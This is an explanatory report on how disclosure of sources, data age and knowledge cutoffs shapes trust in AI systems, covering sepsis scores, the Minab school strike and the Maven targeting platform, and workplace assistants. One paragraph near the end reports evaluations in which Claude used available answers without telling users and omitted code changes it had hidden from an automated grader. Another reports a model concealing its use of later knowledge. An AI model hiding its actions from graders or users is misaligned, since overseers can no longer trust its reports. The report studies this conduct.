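*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei et al., 2026) examines how buyers respond when an AI system's quality is hidden. The title refers to a classic economic argument that buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones may refuse to pay for either. In a simulated market for AI systems, the researchers varied how common low-quality systems were and how much participants were told about the systems. They compared participants' choices with those of an ideal decision-maker who used the information correctly. Hidden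 quality discouraged people from adopting AI systems, including ones that would have helped them. Even partial disclosure could improve their decisions.

Partial disclosure can help a doctor decide whether to use a tool. Suppose she is right 80% of the time on her own. Half of the tools on the market are right 90% of the time and the other half 60%, so a tool chosen at random is right 75% of the time on average, and she should ignore it. With full disclosure, she would use only the good tools and be right 90% of the time. Suppose instead she learns only whether a tool passed an outside test, which 80% of good tools and 20% of bad ones pass. A tool that passed is right 84% of the time on average (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60), so she should use it.

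This works only if good tools pass the test more often than bad ones. If both pass equally often, she is back to 75%. Bad tools may pass as often as good ones when the test is an AUROC that includes predictions made after treatment has begun, since a model can then do well by repeating what doctors already suspect. The market experiment concerned the quality of AI systems, while a doctor using a sepsis alert needs to know how its information overlaps with hers.

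### What a doctor would have needed to see

The hospital stays in the Michigan studies ended years before HTI-1 took effect. Even if the attributes had been available then, they probably would not have revealed the problem to a doctor at the bedside.

| What would have helped | Whether HTI-1 required it |
|---|---|
| Whether the score uses antibiotics, fluids or culture orders | No, the inputs it named were personal characteristics, social circumstances and health status |
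| How accurate the score is before staff act | No, it required measures of accuracy but not for this period |
| What made this patient's score rise | No, the attributes described the tool in general |
| Whether anyone had tested the tool on outside data | Yes, with the results where available |

The last row could have helped a hospital committee. If a card for the first version had reported an AUROC of 0.63 from Michigan next to Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83, the committee would have had good reason to run its own test. But the committee would still have had to guess why the results differed.

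Standard measures of accuracy can even favour the wrong model. In the example of the 1,000 patients, the first model uses only culture orders. A second model uses only vital signs and flags 50 of the 100 patients with sepsis, including ten of the 20 whom doctors missed, and 90 of the 900 without it.

| | Reads culture orders | Reads vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis it catches | 80% | 50% |
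| Alerts that are correct | 47% | 36% |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Patients with sepsis it catches whom doctors missed | 0 | 10 |

A committee that compared the two cards would choose the first model, even though that model helps nobody. To choose correctly, the committee would need the last row, which a hospital can approximate from its own records. For each patient who turned out to have sepsis, the hospital can check whether the first alert came before or after the first culture order or dose of antibiotics. This estimate will miss patients whose sepsis nobody recognised, but it would show how often the alert came first.

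The doctor may need only one sentence, such as "This score rises when you order cultures or start antibiotics." She could then discount an alert that follows her own orders and take more seriously an alert about a patient nobody has treated. This resembles the rule that the Colorado social workers learned about their risk score. She could learn it in training, without opening a card.

A display could also show what had changed, for example "Score rose from 4 to 8 after antibiotics started at 14:10." This message would describe one patient at one moment, so a doctor would have a reason to read it each time. Hospitals would have to test whether it helps. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment knew that the AI had read the same image and still counted the evidence twice, and a doctor might do the same with her own orders. She might also start dismissing every alert as a repeat of what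 she already knows, including the few that identify a patient everyone has overlooked.

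## The Minab school strike and the age of target data

Military target records can be ten years old, while much of the data behind a sepsis score is only hours old. A target entry that reads "naval facility" looks the same whether someone checked it last week or a decade ago. If users know where an AI system gets its facts but not how old they are, they still cannot tell what the system knows. People who ask a language model about events after its knowledge cutoff have a similar problem.

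Target records become less reliable as they age. Suppose every record on a target list was correct when written, and each site has a 0.5% chance per year of being converted to civilian use. A one-year-old record then has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, and a ten-year-old record has a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰). On a list of 200 targets, about one record would be wrong if all were a year old, and about ten if all were ten years old. A planner who can't see the records' ages doesn't know which ones to recheck first.

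### What happened in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports 156 deaths, including 120 children. Airwars (2026), a London-based group that tracks civilian harm in war, counts at least 157. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed.

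Two people briefed on the military's preliminary findings told CNN in March that US forces had hit the school by mistake while attacking a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The CNN story, carried by KSL as *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, says that US Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had created the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Central Command received the results of a fuller investigation in April, but the Pentagon had not published them by November 26. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in June that he did not think the US was to blame.

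Most of what is publicly known about the causes comes from anonymous officials who spoke to a few news organisations, mainly CNN, Bloomberg, the New York Times and the Associated Press (AP). Dozens of other outlets repeat these organisations' reports, so a claim that appears in five places may have only one source.

Throughout the campaign, the US military used the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled platform developed by the US software company Palantir. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, Maven combines more than 150 data inputs and cuts hours of targeting work to minutes. O'Connor writes that the US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with its help. Officials told Bloomberg that the school was entered into Maven with its old military classification and was among the targets the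 system recommended for the first day.

There are three possible explanations for why nobody stopped this: the record was so out of date that any process would have passed it on, Maven hid the record's age, or people could have checked the site but did not.

### A school listed as a naval facility

The school building once belonged to the base, and satellite images from 2013 show both in one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. The military's main targeting database still listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

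At least one US analyst noticed changes at the site and wrote a remark about them in 2019, but the digital tool the analyst used had no link to the targeting database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Other staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, and nobody corrected the database entry.

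It is not clear how many people learned of the discovery. The New York Times reported that the analyst told one other person. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that a US official told the AP that the analyst had identified the building as a school but that the people who develop targets did not know. This resembles a hidden profile in which the member with the decisive fact is absent from the discussion. The military had the information, but the people choosing targets had no reason to ask for it.

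The later reviews also show why a single date on a record can mislead, because an entry reviewed last year may still rest on much older evidence. In this case, targeting officials reportedly used images that nobody had updated in seven years.

The official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual updates. Its more automated replacement, MARS, is in use but years behind schedule, so MIDB remains the authoritative source. Stale records predate this war. In the mid-2010s, some US targeting data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and when relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, staff needed more than a year to update the critical records there. The New York Times (2026) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency had historically given Iran's navy less priority than its missiles, which may help explain why this record stayed wrong.

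Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, makes the best case that the outdated target record was the main cause. The compound had probably been on a target list that the US compiled over decades. Reviewers would normally have rechecked the entry 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but if they had only old information, they had little reason to doubt it. The same mistake could have happened in an entirely manual process.

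The old record explains how the building got onto the target list. But a different process might have removed it, because, as Albergotti points out, an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have revealed the school.

### Warnings and missed checks

The strongest evidence that people could have caught the error comes from a July CNN report, described in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). Three people familiar with the matter said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts to re-verify old information, and that senior commanders set these alerts aside to move quickly. Two of the sources said this decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the report.

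Summaries of the CNN report differ on how specific the warnings were. Straight Arrow News describes warnings that some Iranian records were outdated. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), an article by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that both MIDB and MARS carried notices that information about Iranian targets had to be updated before use. Commanders would have had a specific reason to recheck the school if a warning had been attached to its own entry. A general notice about Iranian records would have given them much less information about any one target, but it would still have been a reason to check the list before approving it.

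Analysts had little time to act on either kind of warning. Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, so analysts first updated records of mobile, high-threat targets such as missile launchers and aircraft. This order made some sense because a launcher can move in an hour, but a building's use can also change. Satellite images from December 2025 showed people apparently playing in the school's yard, so a check shortly before the war could have revealed the mistake.

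Staff had other chances to find the school:

- Commanders can start an optional process called target vetting, in which officials review the intelligence behind a target and any new images. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be "unthinkable" to skip this before the first day of a campaign. Central Command did vet targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it started this particular process, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.
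- A specialist in preventing civilian harm could have reviewed the site. Nobody did, and the rules did not require it. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team of such specialists from ten people to one.
- Planners could have consulted the Pentagon's no-strike list of protected places such as schools and hospitals. But a former Pentagon official, Wes Bryant, said it was well known to be out of date, and that staff cuts had stopped his office's work on updating it. Someone who checked the list might not have found the school there.

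The laws of war require an attacking force to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military (Human Rights Watch, 2026). In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had failed to do so and had committed a war crime. It concluded that US forces acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian site (The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). The US State Department rejected the findings.

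The mission's account also suggests that an old database entry was not the only reason for the strike. The mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact, which fits a record that still listed the building as military (described in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). But it also said that the US had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If that is right, planners had a more recent reason to strike as well as the old classification, and failed to verify either one. The anonymous officials focused on the classification.

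### What Maven's users knew about the record

Some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, officials told Bloomberg. The reason is unclear, but they may have assumed that a system with over 150 inputs would detect when two of them disagreed. Someone who believes that software flags outdated records will treat the absence of a warning as evidence that a record is current. This failure of metaknowledge could happen even if the record's date was on the screen.

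According to NDTV, Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data Maven uses or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was to blame. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Some users may therefore have misunderstood what Maven checked, even if Palantir is right about its obligations.

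Since the strike, Palantir has reportedly changed its software to re-review the underlying intelligence and flag errors that human reviewers may have missed. This suggests that Maven previously did less of this checking, or none, but does not show that it malfunctioned. Outsiders cannot properly test the company's claim about fault while the Pentagon's findings remain secret.

None of these accounts describes what Maven displayed about the school. It may have shown the age of the record, the warnings from MIDB and MARS, both or neither. Aydogan's summary of the CNN report does not name the platform that contained the alerts. A clearer display might have mattered a great deal if the alerts stayed in the older databases, but it might have made no difference if commanders saw them and went ahead anyway. The public evidence does not establish which happened, so the strike offers no lesson about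 how to design such an interface.

The role of Anthropic's language model, Claude, is just as uncertain. In March, the New York Times reported that Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and neither shows that Claude processed the school's record.

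More than 120 House Democrats asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March what part AI had played in identifying the site. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly, citing its investigation.

### Automated checks on old records

Some targeting experts hope that AI will find such errors in future. Software could compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. The Pentagon introduced a similar project in June. Such a check might well have found this school, since even Iranian business listings included it.

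But automated checks would produce more warnings, and if CNN's sources are right, commanders had already set warnings aside before this strike. Someone would still need the time to investigate each mismatch and the authority to remove a target. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up such errors if it merely copied existing military tasks. He put more weight on whether anyone assesses the results of an operation.

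As of early July, the military had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a strike of this importance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. One official told CNN that the review could not run alongside the independent investigation, but another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a leaked assessment had contradicted the president. Central Command had also restricted the investigators' interview findings to a few officers, even though the US was still launching strikes on Iran.

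## Workplace assistants with changing sources and memory

The information behind a workplace assistant's answer can change from one question to the next, whereas the military's record of the Minab school stayed the same for years while the building changed. The software behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot selects much of its material anew for each question, including web pages, files and notes about the user. Someone who worked out what information an assistant had one day may therefore be wrong about what it has the next.

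### What can change between two questions

An employee might ask how much notice the company must give before closing a site, then ask again a week later. The second answer may come from a different model with a different knowledge cutoff. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* listed seven Claude models with cutoffs from August 2023 to January 2026.

The assistant may also search the web one week and answer from training data alone the next. Models often skip search even when it is switched on, and answers given with and without it can look equally confident.

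According to Microsoft, Copilot shows people only company content they have permission to view, and combines it with their own meetings, emails and chats. Administrators decide whether it can search the web, and only people with a paid subscription can use it with work data. Its sources can also grow without the employee doing anything. itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot will use private community and event content* reproduces a notice that Copilot would start drawing on private communities and events by default between May and late June 2026.

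Information can get lost in a long conversation because a model can work from only so much text at once, a limit called its context window. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a limit of 1 million tokens, or very roughly 750,000 English words. Few conversations get that long, but large files and an AI agent's search results use up the same space, and some models have smaller windows. When the window is full, the software has to drop or condense some of the text. The employee can still scroll up to the message where she said the site has 90 workers, but the model may no longer have it.

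Memory gives an assistant facts about the user. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. ChatGPT looks for this context only when it seems likely to improve the answer. Memory can also change what the assistant searches for, so two people who type the same words may trigger different searches.

The main products show users something about most of these layers.

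| Layer | What users can see | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A cutoff date for the model | Whether the model retained a particular fact |
| Web search | Links beside the answer | Pages the software read but did not cite |
| Company files | In Copilot, citations in the text and a list of sources | Files the user may not open, or that the search missed |
| Conversation | Every message on the screen | Which messages the model still has |
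| Memory in ChatGPT | A "Sources" list under some answers | Influences that the list omits |
| Memory in Claude | A page of remembered topics, and links to past chats it refers to | The chat behind a memory, if the user has deleted it |

The last row follows from Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, which explains that a memory remains after the user deletes the conversation it came from.

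Descriptions of these displays can overstate what they show. UD's *The Hidden Memory Problem in Every ChatGPT Conversation* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's list, introduced on consumer plans on May 5, 2026, lets people see exactly which memories, chats, files and emails shaped an answer. OpenAI, however, warns that the list may not show every factor. Microsoft promises "complete visibility" into the sources Copilot referenced, but this would not cover a file that Copilot read but didn't reference.

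### Two colleagues with different permissions

A manufacturer has 14 weeks to fill an order. Its sales manager and its operations manager each ask Copilot how long production will take. Both can read the original order for 6,000 units and a production plan with a rate of 1,000 units a week. The sales manager also has an email in which the customer raises the order to 9,000. The operations manager can open a restricted maintenance file that lists the upcoming closure of one of the two production lines, which will halve the rate.

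| | Units | Units per week | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales manager's answer | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9 weeks |
| Operations manager's answer | 6,000 | 500 | 12 weeks |
| With all the facts | 9,000 | 500 | 18 weeks |

At the meeting, they might argue about whether the order will take 9 weeks or 12, then accept it because both answers meet the deadline. The company would deliver four weeks late. Both assistants did the sum correctly and cited real files. The permissions and mailboxes created a hidden profile. A more capable model with the same files could easily give the same two answers.

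If the managers compared their lists of sources, they would probably find the problem quickly. The sales manager could not open the maintenance file, but the operations manager could tell her what it meant for the schedule, if he was allowed to. Sharing only their chats might not be enough. In ChatGPT, for example, a shared link leaves out the memory sources, so a colleague would see the answer but not which personal context it used.

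The managers could also be misled when the assistants agree. Without the email and the maintenance file, both assistants would have read the same plan and answered "6 weeks". The managers might then have treated the two answers as independent confirmations, even though both came from the same outdated plan.

### Why one cutoff date is not enough

A developer's stated cutoff is the easiest fact to find about a model's knowledge, but it is only a rough guide. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from an "effective cutoff", the date that best matches what a model demonstrably knows from a particular source. The two often differed drastically, and one model could have different effective cutoffs for different sources. One reason for the gap is that recent copies of the web still contain a lot of old text.

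Later studies have estimated when individual models' knowledge ends. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for sudden drops in answer quality. They also recorded the cutoff dates that some models gave when asked.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Cutoff the model gave | Where answers got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
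| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2023 | Late 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | – | Somewhat from February 2023, sharply from December 2024 |

A drop can occur even when the model has the information. Developers train models to decline questions about recent events. Claude Sonnet 4 declined nearly half of the questions about the period between its two drops.

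The measured cutoff date also depends on the subject tested. Pęzik and colleagues put the likely cutoff of Meta's Llama 3.3 at October 2023, close to the stated date of December 2023. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 70-billion-parameter version's accuracy on US financial data, such as monthly inflation and share prices, fell to chance after mid-2021. The gap may exist because news stories, unlike a month's exchange rate, get repeated on thousands of web pages. For GPT-5, the cutoff measured by the same financial test matched the stated one of September 2024.

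Some developers now publish two dates, one for reliable knowledge and one for all training data. *FinCutBench* (2026) lists these as February 2025 and July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and its own test found a drop in February. Anthropic's help page for ordinary users gives only the July date. A manager who reads that page and asks about a rule that changed in May 2025 would reasonably expect a current answer but might not get one.

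The European Union requires more disclosure about training data, but at a similarly general level. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, although they have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. The European Commission's template asks for the main types of data and their rough size, the large public datasets, the most heavily scraped web domains, whether the developer used data from its own users, and the date of the latest data. This is more specific than the usual description. Anthropic (2026), for example, describes Claude Sonnet 5.5's training data as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and other sources such as synthetic data. A reader of an EU summary could learn that a model trained on a particular news site, but not whether the model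 retained a given article or used it in a particular answer. The summary also leaves out everything the assistant receives after training, including search results, files and memory. Like the US health rule's source attributes, it describes the product rather than individual answers, which is reasonable for a document meant largely to help copyright holders.

### Asking the assistant what it knows

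An employee who can't find this information might ask the assistant. But a language model has no catalogue of its training data to consult. It generates statements about its own knowledge the same way it generates any other text, so they can be wrong.

Qian and colleagues tested this with 2,226 dated facts. For each one, a model first chose the right value from a short list, usually of four. In a separate question, it chose a value together with either "I know this value" or "I do not know this value". They measured accuracy on 1,340 of the facts, excluding those that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure. Guessing would have been right about 27% of the time.

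| Model | Correct answers | Facts it claimed to know | Accuracy when it claimed to know | Accuracy when it claimed not to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5 was nearly always right when it claimed to know a fact, so those claims were useful. Its statements that it did not know were much less informative, though some may have been sensible, because it is easier to recognise a share price among four options than to recall it. The small Qwen model made the opposite mistake by claiming to know most of the facts while doing little better than chance. An employee cannot easily tell which kind of model she is using.

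Instructions can make the problem harder to notice. When the researchers told GPT-5 to answer as if it were a date just before the event, the share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed (76% to 75%). It was still using what it knew but rarely said so. A team that asks for a forecast "using only what we knew in March" could therefore get an answer that draws on later information but is presented as a forecast.

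Models can also leave things out when they describe their own work. Anthropic gives Claude programming tasks in which the answer is already within reach, for instance in a newer version of the software, and measures how often Claude uses it without telling the user. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did this less often than its predecessor, but still did it sometimes. In another test, researchers gave the model records of sessions in which Claude had hidden code changes from an automated grader, and asked it to summarise the work. Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the hidden changes in 96.2% of its summaries. The researchers could only find the omissions in the rest because they had a separate record of what the model had done.

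### What a log can show

A system log can record search queries, pages retrieved, files opened and memories added to the prompt as these things happen, so it doesn't depend on the model's account of them. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared search logs with citations in about 14,000 answers from spring 2025, all from models with web search available.

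| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Perplexity's Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with no page visits in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citations | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Pages in the log (median) | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Pages cited (median) | 2 | 0 | 5 |

Anyone relying on the citations would have misjudged what Gemini and Sonar had read. These answers came through the companies' developer interfaces, so the consumer apps may have shown more. The models are also old, but reading a page is still different from citing it.

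The logs were also incomplete. GPT-4o appears to have cited every page it read, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI removed uncited pages from the log before sharing it. About 7% of GPT-4o's citations did not appear in the log. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), by the founder of a company that sells software for improving visibility in AI search, lists other things that citations don't reveal, including hidden search queries and pages the system considered but ranked too low to use.

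Even a complete log would not show whether a document affected the answer. The assistant might have opened the production plan and then answered from training data. To find out, someone could ask the question several times with the plan and several times without it, and see whether the answers differ consistently. That is too much work for a routine question but might be worth it before a large contract.

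Strauss and colleagues want companies to adopt a standard record of each search, with a stable label for every document, mainly so that publishers can get credit. The same record would help employees see what an answer could have drawn on. Access to this kind of information currently varies by product. Users can see Claude's searches of past chats in the conversation. Copilot administrators can search prompts, responses and citations, according to Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain*. Anthropic does not log individual members' edits to their Claude memory, so a company investigating a bad decision might be unable to determine what the assistant remembered at the time.

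### What people infer from an answer

When people can't see sources or logs, they judge the assistant by how it writes. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurate such judgments are. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The questions were either multiple-choice on academic subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, or trivia, answered by GPT-4o.

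The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which is the probability a model assigned to its own answer. Participants never saw this probability. On the AUROC scale from the sepsis studies, internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 at separating right answers from wrong ones. Participants' estimates scored between 0.59 and 0.60, only a little better than guessing. Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions.

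In a second experiment, with 179 other people, the researchers varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. People trusted longer explanations more, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They did respond sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were noticeably better.

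Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, though. Most participants knew little about the subjects. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, and the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful helps only if the user has a better source to check. An employee often does, because she can open the contract or call the person who wrote it.

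An assistant's internal confidence would not reveal every gap in its information either. In the production example, both managers' assistants could have been certain of their sums.

### Links and contradictions

Links give people a better place to check an AI's answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of links on 308 US adults, who each used a fictional AI called Theta to help answer eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Theta was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

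| Participants who answered correctly | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta was wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more, whether or not it was right. Links helped in both cases, and helped most with wrong answers when there was no explanation.

The best display depends on how accurate the assistant is. When the AI is right half the time, people do slightly better with links alone (52.6% correct) than with links and an explanation (51.5%). If the AI were right 90% of the time and people responded in the same way, they would do better with links and an explanation (74% against 69%). Both of these figures are well below the 90% that people would get by copying every answer. That gap should be smaller at work, because the researchers deliberately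 chose questions that most people get wrong, and people would probably defer more to an assistant they knew to be accurate.

ChatGPT wrote the answers in this experiment, but the researchers got the links separately by putting the same prompts to Perplexity, so the links did not show what ChatGPT had read. They helped because people could check the answers against them. A workplace assistant could also show people good evidence without showing them what it used, or the reverse.

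Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link to check Theta's answers. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links and didn't click. This may simply be because more careful people clicked more. Even those who clicked usually got the answer wrong in these cases, although the linked pages were generally accurate.

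Contradictions also made people more careful. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that over two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Participants agreed with 70% of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of the other wrong answers with explanations. The contradictions came up by chance in particular questions, so the questions themselves may explain some of the difference. The conflict between 9 and 12 weeks should similarly prompt the two managers to compare sources before they compromise.

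Bad links can do harm. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a large experiment in which links and citations increased people's trust in AI search results even when the links were wrong or invented. Kim and colleagues used real, relevant links, which probably explains why their results look better.

People also seem to make little use of links in commercial products. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI Systems*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. The students hovered over or clicked fewer than a quarter of the references in every product, and their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few to say much about any one product. But they had been told to evaluate accuracy, so people with a deadline may well check even less.

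### How much an assistant should show

The production example is a strong reason to show more information. A short list of files would have let two people find a mistake that neither could have found alone, and showing it would have taken almost no effort. But some of the most useful information is also the most sensitive.

The sales manager would have benefited from a notice such as "One relevant file is restricted." But if an employee asks whether the company plans to close her site, she could infer from the same notice that a confidential file about the closure probably exists. Showing the notice under every answer would reveal nothing, but it would also make the notice useless. Companies can't entirely avoid this trade-off, but they could show the notice for routine subjects such as production schedules and omit it for layoffs or legal disputes.

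Memory raises a similar problem within a team. An employee may want to know that the assistant used her emails or an old chat about her health, but not want colleagues to see those sources when she shares the answer. OpenAI leaves memory sources out of shared links, which protects her but also hides from her colleagues that the answer was tailored to her. A notice such as "This answer used personal context" would alert them that they may need to ask, without revealing what the context was. Logs involve the same conflict, since a record that helps a company trace a bad decision also lets administrators read what staff asked.

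If most people don't open three links, few will read a log with ten web pages, six files and a list of memories. Many workplace questions need only a line or two about sources, such as "Searched your files but not the web. Newest file used: October 4." From this, the employee can learn where the information came from and how old it might be, without being shown anything she can't already see. Researchers would still need to test whether people notice the note after the first week.

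Teams can also decide in advance what the assistant uses, so that there is less to display. In Copilot, users can switch off types of source, such as work data. Claude keeps separate memory for each project. The two managers could agree on a set of files and ask the question once, together, with everything else turned off. They would still have to notice that the email and the maintenance file belonged in the set. Microsoft had planned a feature that would limit Copilot's answers to content the user selected, but cancelled it in September 2026, according to Microsoft's *Content Sources in Copilot Chat* (2025). Another planned feature would make checking quicker by linking each citation to the relevant part of a document instead of the whole file. Microsoft's *Deep citations in Copilot* (2025) lists its general release for February 2027.
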